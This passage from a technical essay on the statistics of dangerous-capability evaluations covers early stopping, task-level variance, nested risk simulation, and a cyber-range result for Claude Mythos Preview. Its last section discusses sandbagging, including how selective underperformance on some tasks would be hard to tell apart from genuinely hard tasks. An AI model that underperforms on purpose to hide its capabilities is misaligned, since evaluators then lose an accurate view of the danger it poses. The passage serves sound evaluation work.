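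Tasks for dangerous-capability evaluations are expensive to write, so a new task rarely costs the same as another attempt. If creating a task costs as much as c attempts, the population standard error for a given budget is smallest with √(cκ) attempts per task. With κ = 1, the best choice is ten attempts per task when a new task costs as much as 100 attempts, and two when it costs as much as four (own arithmetic). This calculation applies only to estimating the average success rate. Estimating κ and forecasting success at larger attempt budgets both need more attempts per task, as earlier sections showed.

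### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

Instead of fixing the number of attempts in advance, the evaluator can continue until the estimate is good enough. Optstop does this with a precision rule and a fallback:

- **Precision.** Sampling stops when the credible interval is narrower than a chosen limit. By default, the package uses a 97% interval, and a typical limit is five percentage points, or ±2.5.
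- **Stabilisation.** Sampling also stops when the interval has practically ceased to narrow. The package fits a line to the most recent widths and checks that its slope is close to zero and isn't becoming steeper.

The rules apply both to repeated attempts at one item and to the average over a group of items, so testing can stop on an item with consistent results while it continues on others. If the average never satisfies either rule, the evaluation runs to its planned end. *Optimal stopping*, an introduction to the package from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), says early stopping is most dangerous when a system rarely succeeds, because a single rare success may be what the test is meant to find. The safeguard described in the section on priors therefore makes both rules five times stricter when estimated performance is below 1%. For example, if the interval normally has to be narrower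 than five points, it must now be narrower than one.

The simulation tested that safeguard with a higher threshold than the package's default. The safeguard delayed stopping from 120 to 910 attempts when it was set to switch on below an estimated success rate of 10%, but the default threshold is 1%. Without the safeguard, the estimate after 120 attempts was 2.7%, which is above the default threshold, so an evaluation using the default might also have stopped there. An evaluator who expects rare successes should raise the threshold.

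Pilditch measured the savings in nine settings, which combined three types of scoring with three levels of performance. Each had about 200 items and ten attempts per item. Early stopping saved between 57% and 97% of the planned attempts (59% to 84% for pass-or-fail scoring) and changed the score by an average of 0.6 percentage points. The lowest success rate was about 5%, so none of the settings involved the safeguard. All comparisons were with the full run on the same benchmark, so they show that early stopping preserves the fixed-set average.

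A 12-task suite leaves far fewer attempts to save. After 120 attempts, the running data give a 97% interval about 12 points wide for the fixed set. Narrowing it to five points would take about 700 attempts, or 59 per task, and the interval for the population would still be about 39 points wide (own arithmetic). An automatic message that the evaluation has reached its target precision would therefore be very misleading about the threat the tasks represent, even though it would be correct for the 12 tasks themselves.

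### Is the spread between tasks chance or ignorance?

In this model, within-task noise is aleatory and uncertainty about the mean is epistemic. Whether the between-task spread is aleatory or epistemic depends on the threat scenario.

If criminals run an AI system against many companies they know little about, each company is a random draw, and some will have weak networks. The spread across companies is then a real part of the scenario, and further testing cannot remove it. With enough companies, the differences between them average out, and the proportion that the system breaks into settles near μ.

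If a government is worried about one particular power grid, the system's success rate against that grid is a fixed number, and the spread reflects the government's uncertainty about it. Under Beta(0.25, 0.75), the standard deviation of that success rate is 31 percentage points before any test. Ten attempts at a faithful replica would reduce it to about 9 points on average (own arithmetic). Those attempts would hardly change the estimate for random companies, because the replica is only one more task.

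The label matters when there is more than one attempt, although the criminals and the attacker of the grid both have a 25% chance on their first. If the criminals attack ten companies once each, they have about a 94% chance of at least one success. Ten attempts at the grid have a 55% chance, which is an average over grids that the system would almost certainly break into and grids that it would almost certainly not. The label also affects what the evaluator should test next, which is the grid itself in the attacker's case and a wider range of targets in the criminals' case.

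Attackers who can recognise weak networks fit neither description, because they will choose those targets and succeed more often than the population mean. Under Beta(0.25, 0.75), there is a 43% chance that the system's success rate would exceed 90% on at least one of ten random targets (own arithmetic). For such attackers, the upper tail of the distribution matters more than its mean, and the evaluator should model the choice of target explicitly.

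### Population variability in nuclear risk assessment

Engineers who assess nuclear risks have long worked with data of the same structure. They estimate the probability that a component, such as a valve or a switch, fails when called upon, using counts of failures and demands from several sources. The sources correspond to tasks, the demands to attempts, and the component failures to the AI system's successes. *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Atwood, LaChance and colleagues, 2003), produced for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, is a reference work on estimating such quantities.

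Cao (2014), in *Development of Population-Variability Distribution Using Maximum Likelihood Method*, gives an example with interlocks, safety devices that block an operation under unsafe conditions. Their failure probability varies between sources according to a lognormal distribution, so its logarithm is normally distributed. The likelihood for each source averages over the unknown failure probability, just as the beta-binomial averages over θ. Maximum likelihood then estimates the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm. Like empirical Bayes, it gives a single value for each parameter, so a risk analyst has to add the uncertainty about the two parameters separately.

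A lognormal distribution suits rare failures but works poorly for AI tasks because it has no upper limit. One with the same mean and standard deviation as Beta(0.25, 0.75) would give about 3% of tasks a success probability above 1 (own arithmetic). A beta distribution, or a normal distribution of log-odds, keeps every probability between 0 and 1.

The valve comparison also helps clarify whether a distribution represents chance or ignorance. A population distribution for valves describes how plants differ, and it can also serve as the prior for a single plant, whose own record then updates it. The partial pooling formula treats a single task the same way. However, an attacker can choose the target where success is most likely, and valve failures involve no such choice. Developers also replace AI systems within months, which leaves little time to accumulate a record for any one of them.

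### A simulation with two loops

A risk model that uses the estimate should keep chance and ignorance apart until the end. The standard method puts one simulation inside another:

1. In the outer loop, draw μ and κ from their posterior distribution.
2. In the inner loop, draw the tasks in the threat scenario from the beta distribution with those parameters.
3. Still in the inner loop, simulate the attempts at each task and record whether the harmful outcome occurs.
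4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The share of runs with the harmful outcome is its probability for this outer draw.
5. Return to step 1 until there are enough outer draws, and report the distribution of the resulting probabilities.

The three rows below show what the inner loop would return for three possible outer draws. They keep κ at 1 and take the mean at the centre and the two ends of the population interval (own arithmetic):

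| Mean in the outer draw | At least one success, ten attempts at one random task | At least one success, one attempt at each of ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 19% | 52% |
| 25% | 55% | 94% |
| 43% | 77% | more than 99% |

A single loop that draws everything at once gives the correct average for each column but doesn't show the range. Someone choosing between two safeguards may need only the average. The range shows how much a larger evaluation could still change the answer. It also shows that the forecasts would share errors. If the mean is really 43%, every forecast for every target is too low.

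When the scenario concerns one particular task, the outer loop should draw that task's success probability. For an untested task and ten attempts, with the parameters fixed at their fitted values, the chance of success is below 10% in 29% of outer draws and above 90% in 39% (own arithmetic). The average chance across draws is still 55%. If the task is one of the 12 tested, the outer loop should draw from that task's posterior.

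The inner loop needs enough runs that its sampling error is not mistaken for ignorance. When the true probability is 50%, the estimate has a standard error of about five percentage points with 100 inner runs and half a point with 10,000 (own arithmetic). For simple scenarios, the pass@k formula can replace the inner loop. Simulation is necessary when the scenario has several stages or when defenders respond after a failed attempt.

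### One cyber range, ten attempts

AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that runs from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, it reported that Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. In May, The Decoder, a technology news site, reported six of ten for a newer checkpoint of the same model.

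With a uniform prior on each version's success rate, the 95% intervals are 11% to 61% for three successes and 31% to 83% for six. The intervals overlap widely, but the probability that the newer checkpoint is better at this range is about 90%. Even an 11% success rate is serious if an attacker has several attempts, because it gives a 69% chance of completing the attack at least once in ten attempts (own arithmetic).

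The average number of completed steps captures partial progress that pass-or-fail scoring discards. In April, the model completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. Since three attempts completed all 32, the other seven averaged about 18 (own calculation). The failed attempts therefore got more than halfway on average, and a modest improvement in the later steps could raise the success rate considerably.

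All these intervals describe one network. Variance between tasks cannot be estimated from a single task, so the ten attempts don't show how much the success rate would vary across other networks. An evaluator would have to take κ from elsewhere, and the result depends heavily on that choice. If networks differed as much as the tasks in the running data, with κ = 1, the six successes would give an interval of 11% to 91% for the average success rate across all such networks, compared with 31% to 83% for this network alone (own arithmetic, with a uniform prior on the mean). The Decoder also reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to clear both of AISI's cyber ranges, but two ranges are still far too few to estimate a spread.

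### Errors that more sampling does not reduce

The variance split covers only the uncertainty that the model represents. It leaves out three important errors, each of which can be larger than the widest interval in this section.

**Weak elicitation.** Evaluators may fail to bring out what the system can do because the prompt, tools or computing budget is inadequate. AISI has found that evaluations with fixed budgets can systematically underestimate AI agents' capabilities, especially those of newer agents. If better tools would turn a fifth of the failures in the running data into successes, the true rate would be 40% instead of 25%. That 15-point error is almost three times the half-width of the fixed-set interval (own arithmetic), and further attempts with the same tools would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

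*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) states as a general rule that uncertainty from variation between items, prompt wordings and repeated runs shrinks with more data from the same design. The effects of fixed choices, such as the temperature setting or the scoring method, shrink only when the evaluator averages over several designs. An evaluator who does not do this should report how the result changes with each choice. The scorer can be one of these fixed choices. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) finds that, in benchmarks where a language model judges the answers, the error from a judge's tendency to favour particular systems shrinks only with more judges, not with more items.

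**Unrepresentative tasks.** The population interval assumes that the 12 tasks are a random sample of the tasks that matter. Evaluators usually choose tasks they can build, score automatically and run safely, and real targets may differ in all three respects. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their model, which treats questions as independent draws even though several may come from the same source. In either case, adding more tasks of the same kind would reduce the calculated standard error without correcting the underlying problem.

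**Deliberate underperformance.** A system may sandbag, meaning that it deliberately does worse when it recognises a test. Some forms of sandbagging would leave traces in the counts. If the system deliberately failed half of all attempts at random, it would have only about a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding ten times out of ten at one task, as it did here. Selective sandbagging is much harder to notice. If the system deliberately failed every attempt at the five tasks without a success, the counts would look exactly like those from a suite with some very hard tasks. The fitted spread across tasks would be large, and the 43% success rate on the other seven tasks would be a better guide to the danger (own arithmetic).

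Luettgau and colleagues note that a hierarchical model can estimate the effects of testing conditions, including different agent tools and sandbagging. The model needs runs under each condition. For tools, the evaluator can repeat part of the suite with a stronger setup. For sandbagging, someone must first find a condition under which the system does its best, such as extra training on the tasks or a strong incentive to succeed, and nobody can be sure that they have found one.

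A risk model can still include these errors by drawing them in the outer loop. For each draw of μ and κ, the evaluator also draws an elicitation shortfall, for example between 0 and 20 points, and adds it to the mean. The size of the shortfall is based on judgement or earlier experience with improved tools, because the 120 attempts provide no information about it. The evaluator should therefore report the results with and without the adjustment.
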